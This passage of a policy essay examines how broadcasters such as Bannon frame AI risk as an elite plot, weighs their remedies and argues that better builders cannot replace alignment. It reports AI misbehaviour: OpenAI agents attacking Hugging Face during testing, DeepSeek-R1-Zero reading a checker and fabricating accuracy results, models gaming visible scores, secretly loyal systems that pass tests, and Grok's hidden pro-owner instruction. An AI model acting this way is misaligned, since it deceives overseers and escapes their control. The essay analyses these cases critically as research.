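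The survey respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, Soares was measuring his own persuasiveness, and there was no comparison group that skipped the talk. His argument was also about AI itself, and the survey had no question about trust in AI companies, so it doesn't show how listeners respond when a speaker blames the people building it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast argued about AI risk. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom in their values. A listener who hears only about the builders' bad values therefore learns little about what those guests disagreed on. But the study examined the speakers, and listeners may take away something else.

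To find out whether blame displaces fear, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear different messages from the same speaker. One group would hear that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Another would hear that transhumanist billionaires are building AI to dominate or replace ordinary people. A third would hear both messages, and a fourth would hear something unrelated.

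Suppose the warning about control, heard alone, raised the share of people who think AI could escape everyone's control by 10 points, but raised it by only 4 among people who also heard the attack on the billionaires. Blaming the billionaires would then have reduced the warning's effect by 6 points. If the increase among people who heard both were 14 points instead, the blame would have strengthened the warning's effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the two effects, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of four groups, or nearly 9,000 altogether.

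They should also ask whether people would accept a superintelligence from a company whose leaders shared their values but knew no more than anyone else about controlling it. A listener could come away from the attack on the billionaires still afraid of AI in general, yet happy to let friendlier people build it. Measuring beforehand how readily each person believes in conspiracies would also help, because a story about a hidden elite may work mainly on those who already suspect one. The sample would need plenty of regular *War Room* and Carlson listeners, although their views may not shift much further after years of hearing the message.

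## The remedies broadcasters ask for

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have both signed a demand that nobody build superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Bannon also wants to limit the oligarchs' power and send Chinese researchers home, and some of his guests would like an AI run by their own side. All of these remedies would cause problems for today's AI companies, but only some would help against a machine that nobody can control. Whether a remedy would help depends on whether it restricts the technology, restricts its present owners or gives the technology to new ones.

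A remedy that would let a kind and honest company build whatever it liked protects people only from builders with bad intentions.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the day its president, Max Tegmark, appeared on *War Room*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

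In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute named Bannon and Beck among the leading signatories. It did not name Joe Allen, Tucker Carlson, Alex Jones or Wynton Hall, though any of them could be among the almost 65,000 signatories the institute soon reported in its newsletter. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports that neither Bannon nor Beck immediately responded to a request for comment, so it is hard to say which of the two conditions attracted them.

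The conditions require different things. Suppose a company run by people Bannon admired wanted to build a superintelligence. It might easily win public support, but it would still have to show scientists that the machine would stay under control. The company's good character would not be evidence of that, so the statement would restrain a well-meaning builder too.

The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or who would enforce the prohibition. Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But if Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, no company can meet that requirement, and the proposal would in effect be a ban for now.

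Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the institute's own poll found only that 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95 per cent could include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under a few rules. A better figure from the same poll is the 64 per cent who said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

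Five months later Bannon signed a longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). NBC News reports that its drafters met several times in person and finalised it after a larger meeting in New Orleans in January. NBC News also spoke about the declaration with Allen, whom it describes as a former technology editor of *War Room* and now a senior fellow at the campaign group Humans First. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute also lists Beck among the declaration's endorsers.

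The declaration repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, with both conditions, and adds rules for weaker systems. It says that powerful AI must have an off-switch, and that companies must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body should review it before development and be able to forbid it. In the broadcasts and interviews described earlier, Bannon and Allen have given no account this detailed of how to keep AI under control.

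The preamble also contains a version of the elite framing, claiming that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". But the rules on control apply to every developer, including those who find that fringe repellent.

In May 2026 Bannon joined a third appeal. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes an open letter, led by Humans First, that asked Trump to require safety tests of the most advanced models before release. According to Fortune (2026), more than 60 Trump loyalists signed, and they wanted the government to approve the models as well as test them. Trump pulled out of signing an executive order on AI the same week.

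Some of these rules would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, so a rule that only requires testing before release would have come too late. OpenAI also had an off-switch, but noticed the attack too late for it to help. A review before development might have done more, if the reviewers had foreseen the danger.

The Philadelphia Inquirer cautions that the AI safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, but Glenn Beck has at least voiced them. In *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?*, he describes himself to the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris as "an optimistic catastrophist", who thinks a new technology is great but "could kill us all". Harris supplies most of the argument, comparing AI to a new country of ten million tireless geniuses. Beck's website directs readers to Harris's five steps for controlling AI.

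### Curbing the companies

In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI. An aide said at the signing that AI companies needed "a single national framework" because state rules could cripple the industry, according to Rev's transcript, *AI Executive Order*. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable". He added that the "tech bros" were turning Trump's own voters against him "while they line their pockets", as Inquisitr's *Steve Bannon Says MAGA Will Turn on Trump Over Latest Executive Order* reports. When Congress was considering a similar measure as part of a larger bill, Beck's website had already asked whether only the federal government should regulate AI.

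Bannon's complaint is about greed, but the state laws offered as a remedy would apply to companies whatever their motives. California, Colorado, Texas and Utah had already passed AI laws. Some of the measures that Inquisitr mentions limit the personal information companies can collect, and others require companies to disclose more, so a company could obey all of them and still build a machine it could not control.

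Bannon had made a similar complaint on his show the month before. In a clip from RealAmericasVoice's *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), he says that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than the whole of artificial intelligence faces. Nail salons need licences whatever their owners are like, so this is a better argument for general rules than most of what he says about oligarchs.

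*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also opposes AI monopolies, although it does not say whether the government should break them up. It would deny AI companies bailouts and exemptions from oversight, and require them to be honest about what their systems can do. Executives could face criminal penalties if a system caused catastrophic harm.

Breaking up a large AI company is a sensible response to power concentration because it would make the company's owner less powerful. But it might make loss of control more likely. If the company were split into three, each part could build a dangerous machine, and each would have two new rivals to worry about.

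Penalties and forced honesty are more useful because they change how builders behave, whether or not they mean well. If OpenAI had been required to report the alarm it received in June 2026, someone outside the company might have objected before the July attack. Criminal penalties can deter a careless executive, but they apply only after the harm is done, and no court would survive the worst disasters people fear from AI.

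### Bannon's programme in September 2026

The fullest account of what Bannon wants comes from the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington on 15 September 2026, and from an interview with NPR that week. Nearly 300 people attended the conference, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders spoke first and said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on a treaty to pause advanced AI.

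Sanders also warned that AI cleverer than humans "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon then took the stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk", as Shepard and Birnbaum report. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers." The praise was the closest Bannon came that day to accepting that a machine might escape everyone's control, though it may have been partly a courtesy to Sanders.

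Bannon wants Trump to take executive action immediately while Congress works on a law, because he thinks legislation will be too complicated to pass quickly. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he suggests that the government could then set up a regulator, perhaps one like the Atomic Energy Commission.

That commission is an ambiguous model for an AI agency. Congress created it in 1946 to take charge of atomic energy. It ran the factories that made America's nuclear weapons, and later promoted nuclear power while policing its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because critics thought those jobs conflicted. A similar AI agency could restrain even well-meaning companies by refusing them licences, but it could also end up building AI itself.

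Bannon distrusts the companies that now ask for regulation. He told NPR that new rules could give the largest of them a "moat", meaning protection from competitors. This is a fair worry, but it also applies to the agency he proposes, because a licence that costs millions would be a nuisance to OpenAI and might put a start-up out of business.

He was most specific about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes his demand that the United States "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. China would get no American chips or other technology. He also wants AI companies to expel their Chinese employees: "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China." The New Republic adds that he wants the United States to stop training Chinese students in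 technology and to expel Chinese-owned companies, and that this part of the speech was met with a rather awkward silence.

Bannon puts the quarantine of China first because he thinks it would make a slowdown possible. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, says that America cannot have a moratorium because China would overtake it. Bannon answers that China depends on American technology. If the United States cut it off, he told NPR, "we can then take our time and set up a regulatory apparatus". Someone worried about loss of control could support the quarantine for that reason.

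The argument depends on his claim that "we give them everything", but the expulsions would give China back expertise that it had lost. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

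The policy also fits Bannon's usual story about who is to blame. A week after the superintelligence statement came out, he warned viewers that "Wall Street corporatists and Silicon Valley elites" were arming the Chinese Communist Party with chips, money and AI, according to RealAmericasVoice's *BANNON* (2025). Here he faults the elite for helping China get AI, and that help matters most if AI does what its owner wants.

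NPR reports that Bannon has demanded that American AI development slow down, but not stop, to give the government time to write rules. He told the network that the technology "has some real upsides". His position seems at first to contradict what he signed in October 2025.

The statement prohibits only superintelligence, so a person can support it and still want the AI tools for medicine, energy and education that its organisers say they want. Bannon could also oppose Sanders's bill without going back on his word, because the bill would make the ban permanent, while the statement would lift it once both conditions were met.

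But the statement would allow work on superintelligence only once scientists agreed that it would be safe, while Bannon's slowdown would end once the government had its rules ready, which could be long before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. The September demands that NPR and the other outlets report also do not include a prohibition, though Bannon had just shared a stage with a senator who promised to legislate for one.

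His demands differ greatly in how much they would restrain a well-meaning American AI builder. The regulator would restrain one if it had the power to refuse approval. The quarantine would restrain only the Chinese, and expelling researchers by nationality would change only who works on the AI.

### Putting the right people in charge

Media Matters recorded Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, promoting a Christian economy on *War Room* in 2021. He later applied the same idea to AI, calling on Christians to build their own. An AI built by Christians would free its users from Silicon Valley, but the remedy provides no way to control AI and would place no limit on a builder who shared Torba's faith.

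Naomi Wolf, a writer and regular critic of the tech industry, told Bannon's show after attending a conference in Delhi, "We need our own sovereign AI," according to an account reproduced in *Naomi Wolf* on the blog seemorerocks. She said the insiders she had heard were cheerfully planning a world almost without workers. She concluded that the ownership of AI was too important to leave to the private sector, because whoever has the best AI "owns everything" and "wins all the wars".

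Wolf's reasoning works only if the AI obeys its owner, since a country could not rely on any other kind to win its wars. Her reasoning also suggests that the government should hurry. She complained that Americans had not heard about the "arms race" between nations to own AI. Johnson makes a similar argument, which Bannon has to answer.

The commentary on the blog extends the idea to the people who look after training data. It expresses concern that officials have altered court records and that a sovereign AI might therefore learn false history, so it recommends paper archives "overseen by honorable individuals". It also notes that AI hallucinates and says nobody knows whether this is deliberate. If it isn't, having honourable people oversee the archives will not fix it.

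Elon Musk offered a different remedy when Carlson interviewed him in April 2023, shortly before Fox News dropped the programme. He said he would build a truth-seeking AI as an alternative to OpenAI's. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

Unlike Torba and Wolf, Musk was addressing the machine's own behaviour, since he gave a reason it would choose to spare people. But in that argument he did not explain how an engineer could give it that motive, or how anyone could stop it if it had a different one. In the same interview, he called for a government regulator in addition to relying on the machine's curiosity. A regulator could restrain other builders as well as Musk.

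In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", requiring government agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. He signed it at an event for his AI Action Plan, which Fortune (2025) describes as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster.

The order restrains well-meaning builders, at least those who want to sell to the government and whose aims include progressive politics. But it doesn't address control of AI systems, since an agent could break into Hugging Face and then give a truthful, neutral account of what it had done.

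In September 2026 Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the country had one. He also attacked those who warn about AI in the post, which came two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

According to The Daily Beast, he explained this guardrail by saying that his administration "has stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". He gave Amodei as an example. A president can stop people, including well-meaning ones, but this guardrail works only if he chooses to act and finds out in time. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no order for a president to countermand.

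Bannon rejected this, telling NPR, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on." His disagreement is to his credit, because if he objected only to the people in charge, he might have been content with a president he has supported for a decade.

### Where each broadcaster stands

Beck mostly sides with those who would restrict the technology. He signed the superintelligence statement and endorsed the declaration, both of which would restrict even a builder he liked. Allen's work for Humans First puts him in the same group, although he talks far more about the builders' beliefs than about safety tests.

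Carlson is closer to those who would restrict the owners. When he interviewed Altman, he wanted to know who had chosen ChatGPT's morals, and a law requiring companies to answer would address much of that complaint. The public still would not know whether the system followed those morals. Carlson also gave Musk a large audience for the truth-seeking machine, but that does not show that he supports the idea. There is too little evidence to place Jones or Hall.

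Bannon belongs to more than one group. He has signed all three appeals to restrict the technology, though most of his own speeches are about restricting its owners. He has also given airtime to guests who want an AI of their own, and his plan to expel Chinese researchers sorts people by presumed loyalty. These positions would conflict if an American company he trusted got close to superintelligence before China did. He would be obliged to oppose the company under the statement he signed, but his fear of China would give him a strong reason to let it finish.

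## Whether better builders would make alignment unnecessary

If Bannon's four horsemen handed their companies to people he trusted, that would not settle whether people can control the machines, and whether anyone would be safer depends on that.

| | Benign builders | Hostile builders |
|---|---|---|
| People can control the system | The system does what decent people want | A small group uses the system to dominate everyone else |
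| Nobody can control the system | The system escapes, to its builders' horror | The system escapes, and the would-be tyrants lose out with everyone else |

Replacing hostile builders with benign ones moves the outcome from the right-hand column to the left. This avoids a tyranny in the top row, but in the bottom row the builders still lose control of the machine.

The remedy that Torba and Wolf proposed on *War Room*, having the right people build AI, therefore works only in the case shown in the top row. Anyone who offers it as a complete answer assumes that engineers have solved alignment or soon will.

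The table is cruder than life, since builders can be fairly decent and machines fairly obedient. Probabilities allow for that.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Let *m* be the chance that an AI system escapes everyone's control, and *h* the chance that its builders misuse a system that obeys them. Misuse can happen only in the 1 − *m* of cases where the system has not escaped, so the total danger is *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*.

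The numbers below are inventions. Nobody knows the real ones, and these only show how the two risks combine.

| Situation | *m* | *h* | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Better builders | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Better alignment | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Better builders and better alignment | 0.02 | 0.05 | about 0.07 |

Suppose there are 100 worlds. Under the starting assumptions, the system escapes in 20 of them and obeys in the other 80. The builders misuse it in half of those 80, so 60 worlds end badly in total. With better builders, misuse ruins only 4 of the 80, but the system still escapes in 20, so 24 worlds end badly. Even if the builders never misused the system, there would still be a 20% chance of a bad outcome.

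Better alignment alone does surprisingly little. It saves 18 worlds from an escaped machine, but in 9 of those the builders misuse the machine that now obeys them.

These numbers favor the broadcasters' argument, because better builders cut the danger by 36 points and better alignment cuts it by only 9. Someone who accepted the numbers and could do only one thing should replace the builders. But which remedy helps more depends on *m*. If *m* starts at 0.8, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, the danger starts at 0.90. Better builders then reduce it only to 0.81, while better alignment reduces it to 0.51. So two people who agree about Altman's faults could still disagree about which remedy matters more, because they disagree about how hard the machine is to control.

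For better builders to be enough, *h* must also stay low under every later management, because builders retire, die and sell their companies. If each new management had a 5 per cent chance of misusing an obedient system, the chance that at least one of ten successive managements would do so would be about 40 per cent.

### Careful builders and the risk of escape

The calculation so far understates the broadcasters' case, because it keeps *m* at 0.2 whoever builds the system. A builder in a hurry skips tests, a secretive one hides an alarm from outsiders who might have objected, and an indifferent one worries less about what happens after the machine escapes. OpenAI's staff let testing continue after an alarm in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

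If the better builders were also careful enough to halve *m* to 0.1, the danger would fall to about 0.15, a quarter of its starting value, without any progress in alignment research. This is the strongest argument for the elite framing. It requires only that the builders' ambitions make them careless with other people's lives, not that they share a transhumanist plot.

But choosing builders for their faith, patriotism or affection for ordinary people would not necessarily select cautious ones. A kind founder who believes that AI will cure cancer has a strong reason to hurry, since patients die every month he waits. Even a tyrant has a reason to be careful if he hopes to rule for decades, because an AI that escaped his control would ruin him too.

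Some of the haste also comes from the builders' situation. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that competition could push AI companies to take greater risks and give safety a lower priority. New chief executives would face the same rivals. Carvalho thinks the American government may restrict competition, partly to prevent such risk-taking, but he doesn't expect Western governments to slow AI development itself, because they fear falling behind China and need new economic growth to pay for pensions and health care they can no longer afford. A well-meaning builder might therefore be unable to slow down without rules or an agreement that also bound his competitors.

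Even a careful builder with plenty of time has limited options if he doesn't know how to align the system. He can test it for longer, restrict its access to the outside world and watch it more closely. He can also decide not to build it, which would remove the risk from his own system. His willingness to refuse may be his most valuable trait, but a law against building it would have the same effect without anyone having to judge his character.

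### Whom an obedient machine obeys

As alignment improves, the builders' character matters more, because fewer machines escape and more are left for somebody to misuse. In the example, replacing the builders cuts the danger by 36 points when *m* is 0.2 and by 44 points when *m* is 0.02.

Some researchers who take loss of control seriously have also studied the danger of people using AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and his co-authors from the research group Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator would no longer need people who might refuse his orders, because AI could do their work.

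A head of state might do this openly, by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company might instead keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy. The report also describes systems built to be secretly loyal to one person.

Someone with enough control over an AI company's training could give its systems a secret loyalty to him, while they behave normally in tests and everyday work. The company then uses these systems to help build their successors, which inherit the loyalty. Eventually an army adopts some of the successors, perhaps as military robots that have passed every security check. When he gives the order, they turn on the government that bought them.

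Such a system would be perfectly aligned with one man, though everyone else would call it treacherous. It is about the strongest version of the broadcasters' fear, and a change of management would not remove the hidden loyalty. If honest directors took over the company after the plotter left, the systems would appear to obey them and would pass every ordinary test. To find the loyalty, the directors would need a way to discover a system's actual goals. Alignment researchers need the same thing to find harmful goals that nobody put there on purpose, so even someone who fears only the elite has a use for their research.

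A crude example of a hidden loyalty has already occurred in Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions on Musk's social network, X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when users asked Grok in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation, its displayed reasoning revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump did. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line thinking it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had since removed it. Users could find this loyalty because it was written in Grok's instructions, where a loyalty trained into the system would not have appeared.

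Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies check their systems for secret loyalties, set and enforce rules against helping with a coup, and share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Even decent companies would have to follow these rules, which is sensible because anyone plotting a coup would presumably claim to have good intentions.

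A reader commenting under *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argues that an attempted coup could also lead to loss of control. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily have people oversee it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. If so, hostile builders raise *m* as well as *h*, which strengthens the case for removing them. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would suggest that alignment was working.

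Carvalho is also concerned with who controls AI, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone plotting. He begins with an episode of *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt trades its advice for Ohio and later for supreme power over the United States. Carvalho prefers to see the yogurt as the economic and political elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it for an AI that has escaped human control. He thinks controlling AI is only half the problem, because somebody must also control the people who control it.

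In Carvalho's scenario, a few companies supply much of the world's mental labour, and governments exempt them from ordinary laws to avoid falling behind China. Until now the rich and powerful have needed other people as workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to share some of their wealth and tolerate democracy. Once machines do that work, they lose that reason. He thinks the elite might eventually see no reason for the masses to exist.

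That scenario is as dark as anything on *War Room*, but Carvalho calls it "not a conspiracy, but rather an evolutionary path to a dystopian future". Most of the steps are short-sighted adjustments to a changing economy, and he accepts that the people taking them may mean well. On his account, the top left of the table is not entirely safe either, because decent builders with obedient machines could still create a world where most people have no bargaining power.

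He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome, and so as a reason to take precautions rather than a forecast. He also calls losing control of AI "a genuine concern", but leaves it to others. His remark that AI oligarchy and tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon" comes close to the calculation above, which counts both simply as disasters. But extinction is permanent, unlike the tyrannies people have recovered from. A person who gives extinction more weight should care more about *m* than the totals suggest.

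Carvalho's remedies don't depend on finding a better elite. He would use competition law to limit how much of the economy any company controls, and choose some legislators by lot. He would also have rich countries other than the United States develop their own AI, to preserve a balance of power. But he also warns that competition can make companies reckless, so the competition law might lower *h* while raising *m*.

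### What training rewards

A builder's good intentions have no direct effect on an AI system. Engineers often train a system by having it attempt a task many times while a program or a person scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The builder's wishes can influence this process only through the score. If he wants an honest report but the scorer checks only that the report is complete, training makes complete reports more likely, whether or not they are honest.

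The family with the freezer had the same trouble. They wanted a lower bill and unspoiled food, but they mentioned only the bill.

A system is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting how its work is measured, without doing the work as intended. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for this behavior. The models had to complete realistic computing jobs with several steps, such as searching logs and processing data. They could do each job honestly or take shortcuts.

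One task required a model to prepare some data, train a small prediction program on it, and report the program's accuracy. An automatic checker looked for three accuracy figures and a file containing the program. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and found that the checker never opened the file. It made up three plausible figures, saved them with an empty file, and passed. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman caught it only because a second, hidden check recalculated the results.

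R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of cases, more than any other model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training, did so in 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek's engineers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement, using scores. The result fits the idea that rewarding a system for high scores teaches it to pursue the scores, but does not prove it, because the models' later training also differed in other ways. The samples were also small, with 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks for each model.

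Thaman's results also support the case for careful builders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts. Simple repairs to the test environment, such as removing files that revealed the answers, eliminated almost nine-tenths of the cheating without making the models worse at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that careful training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution. OpenAI's agents also faced tasks they could not solve when they began the activity that led to Hugging Face.

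Making up accuracy figures is very different from escaping human control, so none of these percentages is an estimate of *m*. But they do show that a system can develop behavior its builder never wanted, such as producing false results.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a kind builder would notice the problem and train it away. It adapts a set of simple AI safety puzzles into text, with one score the model can see and a hidden one that measures whether the model behaved safely. Leading models often did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. Further reinforcement learning, tried on smaller models, did not correct this, because those models settled on a rewarded strategy before they came across the safe one.

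In one puzzle that tests whether a system lets people interrupt it, some models appeared to behave safely but had misunderstood the puzzle. A builder who checked only the outcome would have thought they were safe. The researchers have not yet shown that the same thing happens with agents that write code or use other software, so the finding is a warning about testing methods more than about any product on sale.

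### Grok in July 2025

Musk has tried harder than most owners to give an AI his own values. He wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, and he complained when it kept "parroting legacy media". According to Czopek, xAI told Grok over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025 to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler".

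There is no sign that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler, though his opponents could say he got what he asked for, since he had asked for a chatbot that offended people. The praise embarrassed his company a day before it released a new model, and the company took Grok offline and apologised.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). On 12 July, xAI gave a longer account, saying that a code update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which were live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI ran experiments to identify the lines it blamed, which Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering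 and to keep its reply engaging. The company said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage the user, even when the user was posting hate speech.

If this account is right, the incident is weak evidence that good intentions cannot produce alignment. Somebody gave Grok bad instructions, and removing them stopped the behaviour. Better testing would probably have caught the problem, so the incident supports the case for careful builders at least as much as the case for alignment research. Grok also never escaped human control, since xAI could switch it off.

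Still, none of the lines xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have got that material from the users it was imitating or from its training. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reports on a letter in which a group of members of Congress asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The company's head of legal affairs replied in August that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. A company answering lawmakers would naturally prefer that explanation, because engineers can remove a bug quickly, while a fault in the training might require a new model.

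On the day xAI apologized, Musk posted that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a woke chatbot and "mechahitler", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He had spent several hours trying to fix this by changing Grok's instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to News From The States. The foundation model is the underlying system, which learns from enormous amounts of text before anyone gives it instructions. Musk was also promoting the next version, so he had a reason to find fault with the current one. But his post is better evidence than the bug, because it describes an owner who knew what values he wanted, could change anything he liked, and still couldn't get Grok to adopt them.

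Grok's next version, Grok 4, had a different fault. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison also reproduces, when someone asked the model what it thought, it would reason that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI. It would then search for what the company or Musk had said on the subject and try to agree with them. This behavior would suit a would-be tyrant, but xAI treated it as a mistake and told Grok to form its answers independently.

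## How the same charge was turned on those who warn about AI

In September 2026 Donald Trump and his allies used the elite framing to argue for building AI faster. Much as Bannon had, they described a rich and secretive group around San Francisco that wanted to control everyone's future, and both accounts included Altman and Amodei. But Trump and his allies accused the group of plotting to slow AI down.

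Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a May 2026 article in which Wright complained that the pro-AI lobby was smearing Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger as stooges of China. In September the president made a similar charge.

### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that the conservative site PJ Media reproduces. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He was accusing both companies of recklessness, and nothing in the post suggests that either wanted to rule people.

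Coxon believed that Anthropic was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and kept his job there, said Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. He wanted AI companies to slow down together, outside monitors to check on them, and governments to regulate them and eventually reach an international agreement that included China. He warned that people otherwise risked economic disruption, devastating cyber and biological attacks, and losing control of AI systems entirely. Altman, Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies backed him.

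Trump answered on Monday 14 September, claiming that a smart president was enough of a guardrail and calling AI risk a "HOAX" pushed by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The Daily Beast quotes him calling the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" and blaming "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He gave no reason in any of these phrases to think that people could control the machines.

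Trump's allies named the alleged conspirators. According to Dossier, an online publication that strongly supports Trump's position, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, singled out the ideology of effective altruism. That movement uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety work. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the warnings "made up".

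### The same villain with the opposite policy

Dossier makes the fullest version of this charge. It says people who warn about AI have posed as neutral experts while "quietly advancing a hyper political project", and that they want to be "gatekeepers of the AI future" and to create an "AI cartel" that would exclude smaller competitors. It also says they are backed by a network of effective altruist organisations funded by donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who supported Kamala Harris and invested early in Anthropic.

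Parts of this are accurate. Moskovitz has paid for a lot of AI safety work, and Altman spent years recommending an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a donor may pay for research into a danger because he believes it is real, and Dossier offers no evidence that Moskovitz wants to control the technology. It also accuses the same people of wanting both a deal with China and "unilateral disarmament", but a deal that bound China would not be unilateral. Presumably the worry is that China would cheat, which is reasonable, but Dossier doesn't make that argument.

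Entman's four functions of a frame, set out earlier, make the resemblance to Bannon's version easy to see:

| | Bannon | Dossier | PJ Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A few oligarchs run the country and endanger mankind | A few "doomers" want to decide who may build AI | AI companies frighten the public to win protection from the law |
| Cause | Greed and the desire for power | Effective altruist ideology, and big companies' wish to shut out rivals | Financial pressure on companies that lose money |
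| Moral judgment | The oligarchs are irresponsible liars | The doomers are "nefarious, anticompetitive, and authoritarian" | The companies are self-serving and manipulative |
| Remedy | Slow down and regulate | Reject the slowdown and build faster | Companies should simply not release unsafe models |

The first three rows differ mainly in their details, but the remedies are very different, because people can know that a wicked group wants to control AI without knowing what to do about it. The public should stop the group from building AI if that is how it gains power, but should get rid of the group's rules if it gains power by deciding who else may build. A speaker can move from the first position to the second without changing his opinion of anyone involved.

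A claim about how AI behaves is much harder to turn against the person who makes it. Tegmark told *War Room* that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Someone who wants to build it faster has to reply that somebody does know, that superintelligence is not coming, or that the gamble is worth taking. Any of these replies might be right, but finding out who paid for Tegmark's conference would not support them.

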